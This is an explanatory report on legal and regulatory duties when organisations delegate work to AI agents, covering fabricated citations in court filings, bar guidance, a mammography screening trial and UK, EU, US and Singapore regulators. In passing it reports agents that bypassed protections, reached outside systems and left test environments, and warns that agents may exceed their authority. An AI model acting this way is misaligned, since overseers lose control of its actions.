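Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Many of these cases involve people who represented themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counted the American decisions in the same database that involved a lawyer: 14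 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, but only 117 in roughly the first seven weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth-quarter total would be about 200, though late additions may raise it. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also doubts that the problem is large, but the counts can't confirm or refute this because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

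Fewer invented cases may not mean that lawyers check more carefully. In the English bank claim, many of the real cases did not contain the quotations attributed to them or support the point being made. Looking up a case's name in a database won't reveal that kind of error, so the lawyer has to read the case.

### Supervisors and their procedures

Courts and regulators judge supervising lawyers more by the arrangements they make for supervision. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form. Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the rules. Rule 5.3 extends this duty to help from non-lawyers, including outside services.

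The ABA applied both rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Managers should set clear policies on its use, and supervisors should make sure staff are trained and comply. The opinion, which is advisory, allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. This is a reliance condition like those for the invoice agent. Under the opinion, lawyers must still review the analysis and citations in every court filing before submitting it.

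In *Ayinde*, Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed the barrister, admitted that it had no practice of checking the cases barristers cited. Its chief executive, a solicitor, said it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. The first judge held that the solicitors shared responsibility for the document and ordered the centre to pay £2,000 as well.

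The High Court then referred the chief executive to his regulator. It wanted the regulator to consider what he had done to check that the barrister was competent, and how he had responded when the other side warned him that the cases did not exist. A court would ask a trustee similar questions about selecting and reviewing an investment manager. The High Court cleared the paralegal on the case, who had passed every warning to her supervisor and followed his instructions.

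It also said that the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands and meets their duties when using AI. Courts will ask in future cases whether they have done so. Circulating guidance is not enough, since both cases arose despite plenty of guidance.

A firm with a good policy can avoid sanctions even when its lawyers are punished for ignoring that policy. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow over invented citations, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One was a practice group leader who had not checked the citations. The judge did not sanction the firm because it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. In May 2026, by contrast, a federal court in Maine struck out a brief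 over false citations and also required firm procedures and certification (Charlotin's database, under *Fuller v. Hyde School*).

So the law applies two tests to the same false citation. Supervisors can defend themselves by showing that the firm had a sound procedure, but the person who filed the document must have checked it. This division helps small practices less, because the same person often supervises and files.

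### What bar associations say about agents

California has the most detailed guidance on agents, the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The state's Supreme Court asked for it in August 2025 (State Bar of California, *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*), and the bar's trustees approved it on 14 May 2026 (State Bar of California, *Ethics & Technology Resources*). It tells lawyers to increase their oversight as a system's autonomy increases. They must limit an agent's access to client files, and reassess the system when the model changes or when they give it a new kind of legal task. They must never let an agent file documents or communicate with a court by itself.

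Much of this guidance concerns arrangements, but it also makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". If that covers every email an agent sorts, the agent will save little time. A more workable reading, which the text does not clearly state, would require lawyers to review individually anything that goes to a court or advises a client, but let them set limits and check samples for office work.

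Other bars differ in how much they would allow. The Oregon State Bar answers "Yes, qualified" to whether autonomous agents may handle first contact with prospective clients (NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026)). Alabama's opinion applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of agents without creating new ones, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include one on diligence and verifying AI-assisted work.

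A proposed opinion in Florida sets the strictest limits. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that under the opinion, agents should never take depositions (sworn questioning of witnesses before trial), negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A committee will vote on it in the second week of December, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring. The opinion also warns that even an agent that only manages a lawyer's calendar could expose a client's secrets by reading emails, recording meetings or notifying attendees.

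### How a trial changed the check on breast scans

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could be used to select the scans that need a second reader. It enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 and randomly assigned half to standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans.

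The AI method reduces the number of readings because the many scans that score below 10 are read once instead of twice. The standard method takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 scans. If 100 of those scans score 10, the AI method takes 1,100 readings, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction in the trial was about 44%.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They counted the cancers found at screening and the "interval cancers" that doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due.

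| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5% | 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8% |

False alarms did not become more common. The trial ruled out a substantial increase in interval cancers, which was its main purpose. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

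Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have harmed the patient. Later screening rounds should help distinguish these two groups. The trial did not measure whether AI saves lives, so the case for that is weaker than the case for dropping most second readings.

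Before this trial, a clinic that dropped the second reader would have struggled to justify departing from normal practice. Now it can cite randomised evidence, so it is harder for a patient to argue that a second radiologist should have read her low-risk scan. This is the best example so far of evidence changing how much human checking reasonable care requires. Utah's acne pilot relaxes review on similar reasoning, but its first two stages cover only 500 patients.

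The evidence has limits for anyone copying the arrangement. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not support letting AI clear women without one. The researchers tested one AI system in one Swedish region, with fairly experienced radiologists. More than three years passed between enrolling the last woman and publishing the full results, and a vendor could release several new versions in that time, so a clinic that installs an update has to decide whether the trial still applies.

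### What mock jurors make of a radiologist who overrules AI

Someone who supervises an AI may be judged by whether they agreed with it. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants read different versions, in which the radiologist had used no AI, the AI had missed the problem too, or the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

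| Version of the story | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants were little more lenient toward a radiologist who agreed with the AI than toward one who used no AI, but they judged a radiologist who overruled a correct warning more harshly. Participants who were also told how often the AI was wrong were more lenient, most clearly in the brain bleed case. A hospital that keeps good figures on false alarms may therefore find them useful in court.

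These results give radiologists a reason to practise defensively. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 90 of the flags are false. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 89 of them spares those patients needless tests. But if the radiologist also dismisses one true flag, any lawsuit will be about that scan, and the jury won't hear about the 89 correct dismissals. The safest course for the radiologist is to order more tests whenever the AI flags a scan, even if most patients would be better off without them. Radiologists would still review the AI's flags but would correct fewer of its errors.

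The Swedish trial found no rise in false alarms, but American radiologists might behave differently with the same software, because Swedish patients can usually claim compensation from an insurance scheme without proving negligence.

In a second experiment, published in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues varied the radiologist's routine. The AI had again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist dismissed. About 75% of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to about 53% when the radiologist had first read the scan without the AI and then looked again with its result. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the routine.

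This directly supports the claim that arrangements matter, but the evidence comes from people reading a short story online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Reading every scan twice would also take up much of the time that AI was meant to save. A hospital could read scans twice only when a miss would be catastrophic, and its records would have to show that the first reading came before the AI's.

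### Why the two professions differ

A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, but a radiologist has no database in which to look up whether a shadow is cancer. A second radiologist may make the same mistake as the first, and it may become clear only when a tumour appears a year later. When nobody can easily verify each result, it is sensible to test the whole method on many patients instead. This suits mammograms because radiologists ask much the same question about each one, whereas two legal briefs may have little in common.

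The division depends more on the task than on the profession. In 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a federal judge in New York approved the use of software to search about three million emails for evidence. Lawyers would train the software and test it on samples, because reading every email would cost too much. The judge considered whether the process was sound, not whether it found every relevant email. Lawyers have relied on similar methods since, and the contract example in Opinion 512 follows the same reasoning.

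The invoice agent's payments fall between a citation and a scan in how practical they are to check. A clerk can check any payment against a purchase order, but checking the small ones costs more than it saves. A court would have little reason to apply the rule on citations, which would require the company to check every payment, because the company has not promised a court that each payment is correct and its own reliance conditions allow for some errors.

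Personal licences also affect who is penalised. The state allows a particular lawyer or doctor to do work that is closed to others, and can withdraw that permission. A regulator can therefore discipline the individual even when a firm's poor procedures caused the problem, as in the trainee barrister's case. The company's accounts clerk has no licence to lose, so any penalty is more likely to fall on the company.

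### Duties that cannot be delegated

Lawyers use this phrase in two senses. In the first sense, a particular person must do the work. Florida's proposal treats negotiation this way, and English trustees of a private trust may not delegate decisions about who receives its assets. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist (Charlotin). The parties to an arbitration are entitled to the arbitrator's own decision, and no procedure for supervising software would replace it.

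In the second sense, someone may hand over the work but remains liable if the delegate does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty it could not pass to the contractors, so it would be liable if they had been negligent, even if it had chosen reputable ones. The court limited such duties mainly to vulnerable or dependent people in the defendant's care, such as hospital patients, who have no control over how the defendant performs the task.

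The rule in *Woodland* could matter a great deal for medical agents, because a hospital that delegated care to one could not defend itself merely by showing that it had chosen and monitored the agent well. But the rule applies only if the delegate was negligent, and software that owes no duty of care cannot be negligent. Read literally, the rule would protect a patient injured by a careless contractor but not one injured by an AI agent making the same mistake. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been careless in a human professional. The hospital's liability would then depend on the agent's single action, however good the hospital's arrangements were.

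## What regulators ask of organisations that deploy agents

A court looks at a delegation only after it has caused harm and someone has sued. Regulators can ask about it earlier, and some can order a company to change it. Most of what they have published about agents explains how existing rules apply, and little of it is new law, so a deployer needs to know each document's legal force as well as its content.

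### Britain's joint position

The DRCF's four members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* quotes the regulators' view that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The statement creates no new duties, but the regulators use it to warn companies that they will not accept autonomy as an excuse. California's AB 316 similarly bars autonomy as a standalone defence.

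The DRCF (2026) then wrote to ministers on 16 November about firms that were preparing to launch such agents. The regulators complained that firms' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). According to KBY Technologies, the regulators expect a firm to check before launch whether it needs authorisation, assess the risks of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations, and put safeguards in place. Firms must also assess later changes to the product against the same requirements.

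A letter to ministers cannot bind companies, and the regulators would have to enforce the underlying laws one by one. Loosemore sees another gap in the regulators' focus on consumers, because people will also use agents to deal with public services and the government has not said how it will respond.

The ICO has gone further than the joint statement. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that on 8 October the ICO disclosed enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. It has not found anyone in breach. It also opened a six-week call for evidence for guidance and a statutory code on agents. A code would matter more in a lawsuit than a joint statement, because courts must take relevant ICO statutory codes into account.

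### Answering for an agent as for an employee

The most practical British document is the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March. It states that a business is responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes. But a business that breaks the consumer law behind it risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and an order to compensate customers.

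One of the CMA's examples is an agent that handles refunds. Before using it, the business should train and test it on customers' statutory rights and the shop's own returns policy. Someone with suitable experience should then regularly review its exchanges with customers. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply the extra time the shop allows for returns, the business should quickly refine its prompts or workflows. Changing the workflow is the better choice, because ordinary software can compare the date of purchase with the returns deadline and block a wrongful refusal.

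The CMA also tells businesses to keep "a human in the loop, actively checking" the agent's decisions. Its examples call only for regular review, so checking a sample would probably be enough for routine cases, although the instruction could be read literally to mean approving every refund. Customers whose cases aren't checked need a way to reach a person. The DRCF's members warned in their March paper on agents that people may find it hard to contest an agent's refusal of a refund.

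Testing an agent well would not excuse a false statement it made about a customer's rights, just as training an employee well would not excuse one made by the employee. The CMA also warns that a business may break the law if it does not take appropriate steps to train an agent or check that its supplier has done so. The invented company's invoice agent falls outside the guidance because it deals with suppliers, not consumers. If the company used a similar agent for 2,000 refunds a month and it got 0.5% wrong, ten customers would lose out each month, and the company could not point to any error rate that the CMA accepts.

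### What the FCA wants firms to understand

The FCA set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as the financial firms it already regulates. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), a regulated firm must show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress. It cannot pass this responsibility to a vendor.

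The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent does any of these things. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes how companies could come within the rules as their systems gain new abilities. For example, a provider whose agent at first compares loans and later applies for them may have become a credit broker, perhaps through an update that no lawyer reviewed.

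Most of the legally binding requirements come from existing rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms serving retail customers to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA also cites its requirements that products meet customers' needs and offer fair value. To show how these broad rules work in practice, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing schemes. When the regulator outlined the examples, it said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

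The invented company does not need the FCA's permission to pay its own bills. But its bank is regulated, and Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, and whether to accept payment instructions from an agent. The bank may therefore ask the company for a written description of the agent's authority. If the company began paying bills for clients, it would have to find out whether this was a payment service that needs authorisation.

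### "Reasonable steps" for senior managers

In British financial firms, named senior managers are each accountable for part of the business. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can discipline a manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. In December 2025 an FCA official, Rusu, said the regulator would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA repeated in November that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

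The FCA's conduct rules also require a senior manager who delegates a responsibility to take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee them effectively. This is close to the trustee's duty to select and review. Under the rule, the delegate is a person, so a manager should probably give the responsibility to an employee who runs the agent rather than to the agent itself.

A case about ordinary software shows how regulators apply the test. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform run by a supplier in its parent group, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the supplier adequately,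 including by reassessing whether the supplier could do the job. TSB had already paid fines of £48.65 million. A manager who accepts a vendor's assurance that an invoice agent is ready could face the same criticism.

Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, recommends that a manager keep a signed decision listing the controls they relied on, supported by stress tests, known ways the agent can fail, the fixes made and the risks that remain. It describes the legal test as whether the manager took the steps a sensible person in the role would have taken, and recorded them at the time. The advice is sound, though Aveni benefits if managers want more evidence. Aveni also reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the FCA had not explained how the test applies to AI, which left managers to adapt a rulebook written for supervising people. The examples of good and poor practice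 help, but copying them does not guarantee that a manager has done enough.

The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, looked at whether the framework needed replacing. According to Freshfields, it found the current rules a strong foundation but expected pressure on the senior managers regime to grow as agents start to act for firms and consumers. TLT, another law firm, notes that the review calls for firms that fight fraud with AI to show that their controls improve results and keep working as threats change, which is more demanding than showing that the controls exist.

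### The EU's duties on oversight

The EU's AI Act puts similar ideas into binding law, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures suited to each system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's paid testers refused.

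Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Assigning oversight to an accounts clerk who had no power to stop the agent would not satisfy this requirement. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose. It must tell employees before it uses a high-risk system at work, and tell people when such a system makes or helps to make certain decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small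 companies.

Neither article mentions agents, because the Act mostly classifies systems by their use. The high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to essential public benefits. An agent that chooses which job applicants to interview is almost certainly covered, but one that pays invoices is not. Systems that perform only narrow procedural tasks or similarly minor work are exempt unless they profile people.

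General-purpose agents complicate this scheme. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If a manager tells the company's office agent to rank 300 job applicants, the company may have to meet the design requirements in Article 14 for software it did not build. A one-sentence instruction to an agent can make a change that would usually require a project and a budget with conventional software, so a sensible deployer would block high-risk uses it has not approved.

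Like the logging duties, these were due to apply from August 2026. They now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, so no deployer has to comply with Article 14 or 26 yet. A claimant could still cite the articles as evidence of sensible precautions, but a court has little reason to treat a future duty as the present standard of care.

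### American regulators and rogue agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Like Learned Hand's formula, this test weighs harm against benefit, but the FTC does not have to wait for an injured person to sue.

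On 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that a "rogue" agent is responsible for what it does. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson compared an agent to a tool that does what someone told it to do, and criticised language that makes agents sound like people. He wanted the FTC to use its existing powers before Congress considered new laws, and remarked that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan argues that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and which limits the software enforced.

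The conference remark is a useful clue to what FTC investigators would ask for, but it doesn't legally require any company to keep a log. Ferguson has also resisted acting before harm occurs. In 2024 the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson dissented because he thought the agency had to prove substantial injury. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in 2025, after he became chairman.

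The attack on Hugging Face caused harm. On 30 September a senior FTC official said the agency would demand information and compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the inquiry covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments. It has produced no findings. Because it targets two developers and an evaluator, it may reveal little about how carefully an ordinary deployer should supervise an agent.

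Even if the FTC proves a violation, it cannot just order a company to be reasonable. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court set aside an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonably designed data security programme, because the order was too vague about what the company had to do or stop doing. An order about an agent would need more precise terms, such as a limit on which systems the agent can access.

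### Banks, brokers and standards

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued detailed guidance asking banks to have their models validated by people independent of those who built them, and to keep monitoring the models in use. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with guidance known as SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI because these are new and changing quickly. SR 26-2 therefore covers the validation of a conventional credit-scoring formula but not of an agent that can move money. Banks' general duties to operate safely and manage suppliers still apply when they use agents, and independent validation would be just as sensible for an agent as for a conventional model.

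Brokers have clearer instructions. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry body that regulates them under the SEC's supervision, requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance. This standard concerns the quality of the system, so a single violation does not by itself prove that the system was badly designed. Under Rule 3120, a firm must also test its supervisory procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year. The market access rule that Knight Capital broke requires more specific controls on trading.

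FINRA extended its approach to agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025, warning that they may act without human validation, exceed their intended authority or take so many steps that nobody can trace what happened. It suggested that firms consider monitoring an agent's access to systems, deciding where people should intervene, tracking the agent's actions and restricting its behaviour. The report creates no new requirements, but a broker that ignored all four suggestions would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonably designed.

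The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary standards. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents, including work on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. Such standards could eventually let the invented company's bank verify that a payment request came from the invoice agent and fell within its authority. For now the initiative imposes nothing on deployers.

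Some states give legal effect to NIST's voluntary guidance. A Texas law in force since January 2026 prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as intentional unlawful discrimination. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This gives companies a reason to look for their own violations. The defence is little help against a negligence claim, because it applies only to violations of this law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

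Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and corrected their violations. It never took effect. Legislators delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions that applies from January 2027.

### Singapore's framework

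IMDA, whose working group analysed Alice's case, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and does not reduce an organisation's legal responsibility. It is the most useful of these documents to a deployer because it covers delegation from choosing the task to training staff.

| Part of the framework | What an organisation should do | Invented example |
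|---|---|---|
| Assess and bound the risks in advance | Choose suitable tasks, weighing factors such as reversibility and access to sensitive data, then limit the agent's tools and permissions | Let the agent pay matched invoices, but not edit the supplier file |
| Make people meaningfully accountable | Divide responsibilities among staff and suppliers, set points that need human approval, and audit whether the oversight works | Have a clerk approve the 100 largest invoices, and plant errors to see how many the clerk catches |
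| Use technical controls and processes | Test the whole task and the agent's use of tools, introduce it gradually, then log and monitor it | Run a trial on 2,000 invoices, and stop the agent at 150 payments a day |
| Enable users to act responsibly | Explain what the agent can do and whom to contact, and train staff so that they keep their basic skills | Have clerks process some ordinary invoices themselves every week |

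The second part deals with weak review. An organisation that followed it would have to name a supervisor and also check whether that supervisor notices mistakes. The fourth part treats the loss of human skill as a risk of delegation, which is less common in guidance.

The framework does not specify how large a trial should be, how many errors are acceptable or how often to audit the reviewers. Organisations as different as a hospital and a travel agency can therefore adapt it, but a company could follow every heading and still set its standards too low.

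### Before, during and after use

The instruments that ask something definite of a deployer overlap a good deal.

| Instrument and its force | Before use | During use | After a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA guidance, explaining binding consumer law | Training and tests, including for a bought agent | Regular review by someone experienced | Quick correction, and possibly compensation |
| FCA expectations, applying binding rules to financial firms | Any necessary authorisation, and an understanding of the agent's autonomy and risks | Controls that work in real time and under stress | Support for affected customers |
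| Article 26 of the AI Act, binding on high-risk uses from December 2027 at the earliest | Competent overseers with authority, and notice to workers | Monitoring and logs | Suspension, and reports to the provider and authorities |
| FINRA's rules, binding on brokers | Written supervisory procedures | Reasonably designed supervision | Correction of weaknesses found in annual tests |
| Singapore's framework, voluntary | A suitable task, limited access and tests | Human approval at set points, and monitoring | A way to take the agent offline, and clear responsibility |

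The FTC is harder to place in the table because it has not issued a list of precautions for agents. Ferguson's remarks suggest that it would start investigating after a problem occurred and work backwards through the records.

Few of these instruments bind the invented company, but the same file would give regulators most of the information they ask for. It would contain the reliance conditions, the trial results, the payment caps, the name of someone who can stop the agent, and the log. The company would not need a separate account for each regulator, but it would still have to adapt the file to the relevant law, since evidence that an agent pays suppliers correctly does not show that it treats job applicants fairly.

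All five also leave it to the deployer to set an acceptable error rate, a minimum sample size and the share of errors reviewers should catch. Regulators have good reason not to set one figure for every business, but without any figures an inspector may find it easier to check that a document exists than to judge its content.

### Whether this rewards paperwork

Critics of this kind of regulation argue that it will make companies better at writing risk assessments but not at preventing harm. Knight Capital's review of its own controls did not prevent its losses. Similarly, an invoice company could file a policy, name an overseer and log every approval while its clerks approved payments without reading them.

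Experience with surgical checklists gives the charge some support. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals in different countries introduced a checklist. Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly on whether they used one. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals had fallen only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. The two studies differed in other ways, and Ontario's death rate was already low. But hospitals were able to report compliance without achieving the large fall in deaths that had made the checklist attractive.

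Paperwork is also a greater burden for small users. If an assessment and its annual review cost $6,000, the invented company could recover the money in about five days, assuming it saves the full $36,000 a month that its agent might save a median accounts department. A café that saves $100 a month by letting an agent order its stock would need five years. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, asks for proportionate expectations that address points of genuine uncertainty. It has an interest in lighter regulation, but the café example shows why the request is reasonable.

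One alternative is to regulate results. Industry participants in a series of DRCF discussions wanted regulators to focus on outcomes, with requirements that vary with an agent's autonomy. This would let a company choose its own safeguards and would stop it from using well-written procedures to excuse bad results. It could work well for frequent, small errors. For example, a regulator could count the refunds a shop wrongly refused and penalise the shop if there were too many.

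Rare, large losses are different. Take the invented fault that sends $300,000 to a fraudster once in every 10,000 invoices. A company pays 6,000 invoices in three months, and the chance that the fault does not appear is

0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A regulator who looked only at losses would see no fraud in more than half of all quarters at a company with no payment caps, and might rate it as highly as a company with caps. The regulator could find the difference in a few minutes by inspecting the bank's settings. Waiting for harm to occur is even less attractive when the harm is an injury, a leaked medical record or a loss that would bankrupt the company before it could pay compensation.

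There is also evidence that requiring companies to plan can change what they do. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules on toxic chemicals that mostly required factories to study their processes and plan reductions, but not to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear's 2007 study of about 31,000 factories found that releases fell more at those covered by the rules. The factories reported their own releases, so some of the drop may reflect changes in reporting.

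Regulators can reduce the paperwork problem by asking for evidence that could count against the company. A policy stating that clerks review large payments looks much the same whether or not they read the invoices, but a test with 100 planted errors would show how many they catch. An inspector could also ask staff to submit a payment of $10,001 from a test account to see whether the $10,000 cap blocks it, or time how long the person on duty takes to stop the agent and withdraw its credentials. These tests cost less than a long assessment, and a small business could do the last two in an afternoon.

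Companies can prepare for these tests too, for example by warning clerks that planted invoices are coming. Regulators would need to make some tests unannounced and compare the results with actual losses. They would also have to avoid punishing every poor result, because a company that expects a fine for finding that its clerks catch only 39% of errors has a reason not to check. Texas's defence for violations that a company discovers itself is a useful start, provided the company then fixes what it finds.
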